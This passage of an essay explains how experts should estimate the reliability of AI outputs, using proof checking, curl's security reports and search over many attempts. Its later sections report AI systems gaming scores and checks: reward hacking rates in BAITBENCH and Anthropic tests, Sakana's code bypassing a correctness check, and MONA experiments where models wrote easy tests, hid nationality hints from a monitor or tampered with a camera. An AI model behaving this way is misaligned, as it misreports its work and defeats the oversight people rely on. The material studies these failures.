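| 0% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 5% | 0% | 36% | 58% | 62% |
| 10% | 43% | 49% | 61% | 63% |

A single verdict wrongly rejected 5% to 10% of the correct solutions, so it could not meet the stricter limits. Checking proposed errors did better at every limit, especially the strict ones.

These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because Nie and colleagues chose the cutoff for each limit using correct solutions from the test itself, while in practice a user would have to set it in advance. The results with no false rejections also varied widely between repeated trials.

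A more serious problem for unconventional outputs is that the 5% limit on false rejections applies to correct solutions as a group. If one correct solution in eight were unconventional, a filter could reject 40% of those and none of the others and still meet the limit. Nie and colleagues did not report false rejections separately for unconventional solutions, so anyone using such a filter to protect unconventional discoveries should test it on unconventional solutions known to be correct.

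The savings can still be large. If a share *p* of solutions are correct, and the filter rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones and *f* of the correct ones, the number of human reviews for each correct solution found is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

If 5% of solutions are correct and there is no filter, reviewers read 20 solutions for each correct one. At the 5% limit, the vote lowers that number to about 14, checking each error to about 9.4, and extra training to about 8.5.

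In the earlier 1,000-output example, the expert accepted 125 outputs, of which 30 were correct. Reviewing only those 125 would take about four reviews for each correct output, but it would miss the 20 correct outputs the expert discarded. If the trained filter performed as it did on First Proof's problems, it would pass about 406 outputs, including 47 or 48 correct ones. Compared with reviewing only the expert's selection, each additional correct output would take about 16 more reviews. If a review costs 4 and a correct output is worth 100, as in the previous section, those 16 reviews would cost about 64, so they would be worth doing.

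An AI search that finds no errors is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, even after many repetitions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source models, includes a test on 200 mathematics preprints in which the average model found 53% of the broken proof steps. If 12 reviews each had that chance of finding an error, and their misses were independent, all 12 would miss it only about once in 8,600 cases. Yet Nie and colleagues report that their system found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had all missed in a paper on a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 50 years. The reviewers probably shared a blind spot, in which case a different kind of check is more useful than a thirteenth review.

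### Deciding what to check first

If refereeing took 40 hours per manuscript, the 419 or so without a formalized main result would occupy one full-time reader for more than eight years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Signal Desk's source that the alternatives are to read work that may be wrong, wait for others to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Reviewers have to leave most of the manuscripts unchecked, at least for now, so what they check first matters a great deal.

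Ranking outputs by expected gain per hour, as in the previous section, can put one long check ahead of many short ones. Suppose a reviewer has a hundred small claims, and each has a 5% chance of being correct, is worth 10 if correct, and takes an hour to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours and gain 50 on average, or 0.5 an hour. Suppose the reviewer also has one large claim that has a 30% chance of being correct, is worth 1,000 if correct, and takes 40 hours to check. Checking it would gain 300 on average, or 7.5 an hour.

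Checking the large claim is therefore 15 times as good a use of the reviewer's time, even though the claim is probably wrong. With only a 2% chance of being correct, it would still be as worthwhile to check as the small claims. Experts tend to dismiss claims about famous problems fastest because so many have been wrong, but those may be the ones most worth an hour or two.

The reviewer can spend two hours looking for a decisive error before committing to the full 40 hours. Suppose this search finds one in half of the wrong claims of this kind and never leads the reviewer to reject a correct claim. The reviewer then has a 35% chance of stopping after two hours. The average time falls from 40 hours to 28, and the expected gain rises to about 10.7 an hour.

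A filter helps with the small claims too. If it worked as well as the trained system did on First Proof's problems, it would raise the chance that a surviving claim was correct from 5% to about 12%, and the return from 0.5 to about 1.2 an hour. The reviewer should still read the large claim first.

Formalized results can be worth checking even earlier. If a theorem worth 100 already has a Lean proof, the remaining check is whether the formal statement is faithful. Its chance of being faithful is 78% if we go by the *Annals* statements, 39 of which were formalized without mistakes out of 50. Two hours spent reading the statement would then gain 39 an hour on average. This check settles only whether the theorem is true, so anyone who wants to use the method has to read the proof as well.

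Reviewers choosing which manuscript to check should also consider what depends on it. Xie notes that OpenAI's unformalized result on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on another unformalized manuscript in the same release. The result concerns whether a computer can decide if equations have rational solutions. A reviewer who spent weeks on it and then found a gap in the other manuscript would have wasted much of that time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that shared a construction, and a reviewer who started there could have settled all three by finding one wrong sign.

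## Updating the estimate as systems improve

An expert who rejects unconventional outputs without reading them may be relying on an outdated estimate of how often they are correct. Suppose a mathematics department checks 100 AI proofs, finds only 5 correct and stops reading them. A year later, a new model gets 60% of such proofs right. The department still believes the rate is 5%, and it can't use Bayes' rule to update that estimate because it gets no new evidence from proofs it doesn't read.

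### Outcomes that nobody learns

The department faces the same problem as researchers who studied bail judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the known outcomes are not a random sample, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes become known.

A referee who accepts 10 of 100 AI proofs, and later learns that 8 of those 10 were sound, still doesn't know how many of the 90 rejected proofs were sound. The 80% success rate among accepted proofs would be the same whether that number was zero or 50.

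Comparing reviewers can fill part of the gap, as it did in the study of bail judges. Suppose a journal assigns AI proofs at random to a strict referee and a lenient one. Out of every 100 proofs each receives, the strict referee accepts 10, of which 8 are correct, and the lenient referee accepts 40, of which 20 are correct. Random assignment makes the two piles similar, so the strict referee's pile probably also contained at least 20 correct proofs. If so, that referee rejected at least 12 correct proofs, or about 13% of the 90 rejects. This is a minimum because some correct proofs would look wrong to both referees, probably including the strangest ones.

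### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a bias in how people and organizations learn, which they call the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not. An expert who overrates an AI system therefore keeps using it, sees its errors and lowers the estimate, while one who underrates it stops using it and never discovers the mistake.

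Suppose a system is right half the time, and many experts each check two of its outputs. One expert in four finds both outputs wrong and stops checking, with an estimate of 0%. The others each check ten more. Their final estimates average about 53%, slightly too high because of their early luck, though the later outputs dilute most of its effect. The average over all the experts is about 40%, ten points below the true rate.

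Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people keep sampling whatever they think is worse but take smaller samples of it. If the unlucky experts in the example check one more output instead of none, the average estimate rises only to 44%. Denrell also showed that most learners who follow Bayes' rule underestimate an option's value in this situation, so careful reasoning doesn't fully prevent the bias.

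According to Denrell and March, the bias works especially against risky and novel options. Unconventional outputs are often both. They found that slower learning reduces the bias, because people who react less to early failures gather more evidence before they quit. But those people also persist longer with bad options.

### Auditing the rejects

An expert can get much of the missing evidence by continuing to reject outputs but checking a random sample of the rejects. If 60 randomly chosen rejects are all wrong, the share of correct outputs among the rejects is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If the share were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 wrong outputs in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. For other sample sizes, when every reject checked is wrong, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. That gives a limit of about 15% for 20 rejects and about 1% for 300.

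The right sample size depends on the threshold for checking. In the earlier example, where a perfect check cost 4 and a correct output was worth 100, checking was worthwhile if an output had more than a 4% chance of being correct. Ruling out a 4% rate of correct outputs among the rejects takes a sample of 74 that all prove wrong, so 60 is slightly too few.

If 6 of the 60 rejected outputs in the audit turn out to be correct, an expert who rejected 1,000 in total has probably discarded about 100 correct ones, although with a sample this small the true number could easily be 50 or 200.

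The sample has to be random, because an expert who rechecks only the most promising rejects will overestimate how many of the others are correct. The checker also shouldn't know which outputs the expert rejected, since that would hint at the expected answer. Mixing in some accepted outputs would help hide the rejections.

Because systems change, checking five random rejected outputs a month is better than checking 60 every January. Suppose a new model raises the share of rejected outputs that are correct from almost nothing to 30%. An expert who checks five a month then has an 83% chance of finding at least one correct output in the first month, while one who audits once a year might not notice the change until the following January.

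### When a new model replaces an old one

Suppose the mathematics department starts checking again and finds that 12 of the new model's first 20 proofs are correct. If it adds these to the old record of 5 in 100, the combined rate is 17 in 120, or 14%. If it ignores the old record, the rate is 60%, but with only 20 proofs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

A compromise is to count each old case as a fraction *w* of a new one:

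estimated rate = (*w* × old correct + new correct) / (*w* × old total + new total)

If we give the old record a tenth of its weight, it counts as 0.5 correct proofs out of 10. The estimate is then 12.5 out of 30, or 42%.

| Weight of each old case | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 1/2 | 21% |
| 1/10 | 42% |
| 1/20 | 49% |
| 0 | 60% |

The weight can change what the expert should do. In the earlier 1,000-output example, the expert's doubt had a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the same expert doubts one of the new proofs, a starting estimate of 14% that it is correct falls to 7%, and an estimate of 42% falls to 24%. The fallible check in the section on costs was worthwhile only above about 22%, so the expert should reject the proof under the first estimate and check it under the second.

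The department can choose the weight by estimating how much the success rate usually changes when a new version arrives. If the old rate is *r* and it typically changes by *d*, a long old record is worth roughly *r*(1 − *r*)/*d*² new cases, because a sample of that size would have a typical error of *d*. With an old rate of 5% and a typical change of 10 percentage points, the 100 old proofs are worth about five new ones, so each gets a weight of one twentieth. A weight of one tenth would be right if the rate typically changed by about seven points.

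Recent gains in mathematics have been larger than that. Between June and October, OpenAI's entry in the First Proof tests improved by two problems out of ten and ProofCouncil improved by three. The problems were different each time, so some of the improvement may be luck, but anyone judging these systems now should give the June results little weight.

The new results can also show that the chosen weight is too high. If the new model's true rate were the pooled figure of 14%, it would have less than one chance in 100,000 of getting at least 12 of 20 proofs right. The new results all but rule out that figure, even as a cautious estimate.

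How much weight the old errors deserve also depends on their cause. If the old model failed mostly by inventing citations and the new one looks them up, the old failures are weak evidence about the new model. But if most of the bad proofs reached the department because enthusiastic amateurs forwarded whatever sounded exciting, the amateurs will probably do the same with the new model's proofs, so the old record deserves more weight.

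Often the expert doesn't know which model produced an output, or when the developer last changed that model. The expert can then give older cases less weight. For example, if the weight halves every three months, a case from a year ago counts one sixteenth as much as a new one. The discount applies to successes as well as failures, since a new version can be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces.

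### Security reports to curl

People who think they have found a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) in the data-transfer program curl send the project a report, and its security team decides whether the flaw is real. The base rate of real flaws among these reports collapsed and recovered within about a year, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described in a series of blog posts.

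From 2019 the project paid $500 to $10,000 for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. Six years into the program, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 (20%) described ordinary bugs. It had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text. The 15% figure is consistent with Stenberg's later estimate that about one report in six used to be valid.

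Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, so the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability.

One report from May 2025 announced a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. Brockmeier (2026) describes it in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. The report looked credible and included output from a debugging tool, but the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. By the time of the talk, around the start of February 2026, Stenberg estimated that one in 20 or 30 reports was valid. In his slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026),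 he warned that the overload could lead the team to reject real reports.

The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Later that month, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood of reports had largely stopped, perhaps partly because of the change of platform. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports.

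The reports then became more numerous and much better. By April, the team was receiving about twice as many as in 2025 and confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report now involved AI. In late May, Stenberg said that more than one arrived every day (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

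A project that had banned AI-assisted reports in January 2026 would have had good evidence for the ban but no way to find out when that evidence was out of date. The curl team noticed the change within weeks because it was still assessing reports. But in October, Stenberg complained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that a sizeable portion of users still believed the project was suffering from made-up reports, which had practically disappeared in the spring.

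According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report now takes the team hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer. New findings also tend to be less serious, and as of May the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. In the earlier formulas, *k* has risen and *B* has fallen, so the threshold for checking a report is higher, even though a report is more likely to be valid than in 2025.

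The maintainers were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained an advantage. A quiet July is weak evidence that they had not, because the project had closed its usual channel for hearing about problems. The policy was still easier to defend than permanent rejection because anyone with a genuine report could submit it in August.

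### Payment and better models

The recovery came soon after payment ended, so the money may have been attracting bad reports, but better models could also explain the improvement. A project that still pays should keep its estimate from 2025 if ending payment caused the whole improvement, but should expect better reports if better models caused it.

Ending payment can discourage bad reports, but it can't increase the number of genuine ones. At the mid-2025 rate, 5 out of 100 reports were genuine. For that share to reach 15.5% just by discouraging bad reports, their number would have had to fall by 68, from 95 to 27, leaving only 32 reports in total. Instead, the volume doubled, and about 31 of every 200 reports are now genuine, six times as many as before. Better models, or more skillful people using them, must account for most of the extra genuine reports.

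Other projects' experience also suggests that payment was not the main factor. Brockmeier reports that someone in Stenberg's audience was from a project that had never paid for reports, yet had seen a 600% increase in bad ones. In April, people from 27 other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more and better reports, and they are unlikely to have all recently stopped paying. But this was an informal poll on social media, so people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer.

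Ending payment may still have helped get rid of the made-up reports. People who hoped to earn $500 from a few minutes with a chatbot had less reason to submit one, and the number of reports fell in February, before the better ones arrived. But the platform changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much of that fall was due to money. A project that still pays should probably expect many more genuine reports than in 2025, perhaps mixed with more junk than curl now gets.

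### Bugs and vulnerabilities

The measured rate also depends on what the team counts as an error. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
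| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Therefore, 11% of the scanner's findings were vulnerabilities, and 91% were real problems of some kind. A security team deciding whether to warn users should start from 11%, while a programmer deciding whether to read the next finding should start from 91%, because ordinary bugs are worth fixing too.

A smaller scan in May had a similar result. Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, as Stenberg explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

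The team's standard had also become stricter by November. AI tools try strange combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, and Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that he intended to reject more of the resulting reports. He had good reason to, because each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalog of security flaws, and every entry creates work for security teams worldwide (Stenberg, *a CVE dispute*, 2026). But a stricter standard lowers the measured rate even if the reports stay the same. If the old standard would have admitted five more of the 36 bugs, the scanner's rate would have been 22% instead of 11%.

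The reports also improved more than the recovery in the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities suggests, because more of them described ordinary bugs. In the program's first six years, 15% of reports described vulnerabilities and 20% described ordinary bugs, so about a third identified a real problem. In 2026, before the November scan, ordinary bugs averaged about 43% of reports. If another 15% were vulnerabilities, as in the first six years, nearly 60% identified a real problem.

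The project now makes it easier to catch its own false rejections. Since October 26, people have had to submit reports of minor vulnerabilities in public. The team labels a report "vuln:NONE" if it decides the report has no security importance, and anyone with a convincing argument can ask for a reassessment, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). People are most likely to object to decisions about their own reports, so this is not a random audit, and a lack of successful objections would not show that all the other rejections were right.

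Reporters can also appeal a rejection to MITRE, which rules on disputes about CVEs. In February 2026, one asked it to overturn a decision by the curl team. The bug affected only web addresses with a misplaced dot at the start, and exploiting it required several other unlikely conditions. MITRE sided with curl in June. One upheld decision can't show how often the team is right, but the possibility of an appeal gives the team a reason to be careful. Stenberg notes that the project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real one, somebody else will.

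### Silly mistakes

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from the outcomes they do see. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) found that people expect an AI system to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, correctly answered 82% of the study's 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It did no better on problems that humans found easy than on those they found hard.

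Participants who predicted the model's answers expected it to do worse on problems that humans find harder. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They lost more confidence in the model when they saw it fail an easy problem than when they saw it fail a hard one. They also gained more confidence when it solved a hard problem.

A second experiment involved a chatbot that gives parenting advice, most of which was very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some of its real mistakes, choosing pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they seemed. For example, advice about where to install a car seat doesn't help a parent who asks which one to buy, but advice about baby food is a much stranger reply. The strange mistakes lowered parents' opinion of the chatbot's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Of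 the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones.

The same habit can make people trust a system too much. In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or the AI system should attempt a problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI system was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard problems. But when it had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

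Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts that people who think this way will adopt an improving system too late and then use it for too many tasks. A specialist might dismiss a system for months because of one absurd answer, then see it prove a famous conjecture and stop checking its citations. The participants were not specialists, and people who work with AI systems every day may learn to judge them better. But the studies of radiologists and judges are a reason not to assume this.

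A silly mistake is a good reason to distrust a system only if unreliable systems make such mistakes much more often than reliable ones. Suppose that incompetent mathematicians make a certain elementary slip in 20% of their proofs, while competent ones make it in 1%. The slip then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If unreliable AI systems make it in 6% of their proofs and reliable ones in 4%, the ratio is only 1.5. An expert who thinks an AI system has a 50% chance of being reliable should lower that to 40% after seeing the slip. An expert who applies the human ratio would lower it to about 5%.

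The November scan of curl's code included a mistake of this kind. The one finding that was completely wrong described the problem backward, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who read that finding first might well have deleted the whole list, including 41 real problems. The mistake was a good reason to read the scanner's patches before installing them, but it didn't justify ignoring the other findings.

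Even a small slip matters if the conclusion depends on it. A wrong sign in a proof's introduction may be harmless, but the sign error in OpenAI's October release invalidated three manuscripts. The made-up debugging output in the report to curl was worse than a slip, because it was the supposed evidence of the flaw. Experts can also learn from repeated mistakes. If a system invents citations in a third of its proofs, an expert should look up every reference it gives, though a calculation that cites nothing may be just as reliable as before.

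### Models that guess

A new model can answer more questions correctly than the old one and still be more likely to mislead, because that also depends on what it does when it lacks an answer. It can give no answer, as Siege did on half of First Proof's October problems, or it can guess.

If a model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, the chance that an answer it gives is correct is

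*a* / (*a* + *g*(1 − *a*))

Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 2 wrongly, and leaves 38 unanswered, so about 97% of its answers are correct. Its replacement answers 75 correctly, answers 15 wrongly, and leaves 10 unanswered, so only 83% of its answers are correct. The new model is more capable, but each answer it gives deserves less trust. An expert who heard only that the score had risen from 60 to 75 would wrongly trust its answers more.

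The curl scan suggests that something similar can happen in software security. The scanner was very good at finding bugs, but Stenberg thought it "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". After that scan, a maintainer would be right to read the scanner's next list but ignore its "vulnerability" label.

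## When a high score makes an unusual output less trustworthy

A serious objection to raising the prior as systems improve is that a more capable system finds more real advances but may also find more *exploits*, outputs that score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. AI systems often get their best results by search, making many attempts and keeping the one that scores highest, so they can select an exploit instead of a real advance. Specialists can have trouble telling the two apart because both look strange and have excellent scores. A program that runs a hundred times faster than the best human version may contain a brilliant idea, or it may be skipping most of the work.

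### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

*Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The usual paraphrase of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, passing a set of tests is good evidence that a program works if the programmer wrote it without the tests in mind, but weaker evidence if a computer generated 10,000 programs and kept one that passed.

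Honest errors are enough to cause the problem. In an auction for drilling rights, each company estimates how much oil is in the ground, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a review of research on bias and noise in decisions, reports that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

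The highest-scoring AI output, like the winning bid in an auction, tends to be overvalued. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow the same bell curve. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts will typically score about 3.5 above average but be only about 1.8 better than average. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will score about 5.4 above average and be about 2.7 better. In both cases, about half of the score's lead over the average is luck, but the larger search still finds a better output.

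That reassuring result depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that with bell-curve errors, the link between score and quality weakens only slowly as scores rise. If very large errors are common enough, higher scores can go with lower quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes. Searching harder keeps helping in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak regime, and does harm in the strong regime. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that error and quality are unrelated and found that this makes no fundamental difference as long as extreme values of both are rare.

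An exploit is an extreme error because a worthless output gets a very high score. A long search can therefore end up in the strong regime even if exploits are very rare.

### The best of 10,000 attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a real advance and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an exploit that scores higher than any real advance. All other attempts score lower than both. If the search produces at least one exploit, the top-scoring attempt will be an exploit. The probability of this after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

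| Attempts | Top scorer is an exploit | Top scorer is an advance | Top scorer is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% | Almost never |
| 100,000 | Almost always | Almost never | Almost never |

An expert can be 91% confident that a standout result from a system's single attempt is an advance, because advances are ten times as common as exploits. That confidence should fall to 37% if the same output is the best of 10,000 attempts.

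The chance that the top scorer is an advance peaks at about 72%, after roughly 2,400 attempts. Further search makes the winner less trustworthy. *Decision System Engineering* cites research that found a similar pattern when people used an imperfect score to pick the best of many AI outputs. As the number of outputs grew, the winner's score kept rising while a better measure of its quality peaked and then fell.

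A search of 100,000 attempts still produces about ten times as many advances as exploits, roughly 100 to 10, but the exploits score highest. The objection is therefore a good reason not to trust the highest-scoring outputs, but a much weaker reason to distrust the system's outputs in general.

A better system can be more trustworthy on a single attempt but less trustworthy after a long search. Suppose a new model produces advances ten times as often and exploits twice as often. A single attempt that stands out is now 98% likely to be an advance, up from 91%, but the best of 10,000 attempts is 86% likely to be an exploit, up from 63%. An expert who raises the prior for a new model should also ask how many attempts it took to produce the output.

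A measure that is harder to exploit makes long searches safer. If one attempt in a million produces an exploit, rather than one in 10,000, the best of 10,000 attempts is an exploit 1% of the time instead of 63%, and an advance the other 99%. The chance of an exploit returns to 63% after a million attempts, so in this example, making the measure 100 times harder to exploit allows 100 times as much search at the same risk. A proof checker such as Lean is hard to exploit if the formal statement is right.

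### Sakana AI's withdrawn speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's claim that this code ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard toolkit.

One user soon noticed that a number of the programs had bypassed the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a reposted news report, describes another user who measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results". Sakana apologized, strengthened its evaluation and said it would revise the paper.

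An expert who had dismissed the hundredfold claim on sight would have been right to doubt it. But outsiders tested it very quickly, and their tests also showed what had gone wrong.

Better checks have not ended the problem. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a 104-fold speed-up from the company's own AI agent for GPU programming. The program the agent wrote had been reading meaningless data, but it passed the company's checks until someone added one for whether the program behaves the same way every time.

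### How often agents exploit their scores

The evaluation organization METR warned in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models were exploiting its software and AI research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways, often successfully. Researchers usually call this behavior "reward hacking."

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents use an exploit that is available but not required. They gave seven agents small data-analysis projects, each with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a second set of data the agents never saw. Of all runs, 57.1% ended in an exploit. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for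 most of that drop.

These agents often took a shortcut when one was planted, but the 57.1% isn't a base rate for ordinary research, where nobody has planted one. Six of the seven also showed, in most of the runs where they took the shortcut, that they had noticed the problem, so an expert who doubts an agent's result may find the explanation in its working notes.

Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview, described in an April 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model), on tasks that could not be completed honestly. According to a summary titled *Reward Hacking*, the model exploited the scoring on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 45.0%. When the instructions discouraged exploits, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, such instructions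 lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

It is therefore unclear whether more capable models exploit their scores more often. METR saw growing sophistication, but Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found exploits by all three commercial agents but no significant trend over time. Exploits were far more common on ambiguous problems, though the test included only nine.

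The difficulty of the task may matter more than the model. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy tasks and passes another 5% by exploiting the score. About 6% of its passing answers are then exploits. If it solves only 1% of very hard tasks and still passes another 5% by exploiting the score, about 83% of its passing answers are exploits. If a task is impossible, every passing answer is an exploit. Unless the measure is very hard to exploit, a passing answer to a problem no one else has solved deserves much more suspicion than a passing answer to a routine one.

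### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

A system can also be superhuman on ordinary cases and terrible on strange ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

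The opponent lost even to amateur Go players. It beat KataGo by steering it into unusual positions, where KataGo made losing blunders. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search more positions before each move did not solve the problem. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

Fixing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, training KataGo on examples of the dangerous positions, stopped the original opponent completely, but that opponent won 92% of games after some further training. The second trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it at one superhuman setting,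 using less than 5% of the defender's computing. The third, building the program on a different kind of neural network, didn't help either.

KataGo's excellent record was accurate, but it came from positions that arise when both sides are trying to play well. An expert who used those games to estimate KataGo's chances in strange positions would have badly overestimated them.

The attackers in these studies were looking for positions that KataGo misjudged. A search that keeps whatever an AI judge scores highest also selects for the judge's errors, even if nobody intends it. A judge may agree with human referees on 97% of ordinary proofs and still be wrong about the one proof in 10,000 that a search selected for its high score. If developers repair the judge after finding an exploit, they should run a new search against it, because confirming that the old exploit fails reveals little about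 new ones.

### MONA and the loss of Move 37

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning exploits. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this incentive.

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training chooses each step to maximize the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

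value of a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must base approval on how useful a step seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

Using MONA means deliberately accepting some false rejections. When AlphaGo played Move 37, top players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They point out that Move 37 was good because winning is exactly what a Go player wants. When the measure of success is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery or an exploit, and people may not be able to tell which.

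Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, so its programs scored well on them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

In the second experiment, the model had to summarize each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality in ways that a monitor missed. Under MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

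In the third experiment, a simple simulated agent moved boxes in view of a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from a version of it that used a small neural network. The agent tampered with the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. It did the task as intended 7.7% of the time after ordinary training and 99.9% after MONA.

Those last results relied on an ideal overseer, which Heath replaced with one that had learned to judge from examples. No exploits appeared, but the best version did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might have done better, but these results don't show that an agent can be both safe and capable.

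MONA also stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a copy of the model finish each loan decision and based the approval on the result, the hints about nationality returned. The overseer therefore has to ignore the results of carrying out a plan, which are often the best evidence about it. MONA doesn't prevent one-step exploits either, and a model might still plan exploits for reasons its training did not reward.

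Another objection is that developers have little reason to accept lower scores to prevent exploits they can't see. But they might see the benefit later, for example if programs from a model trained with MONA caused fewer failures in use.

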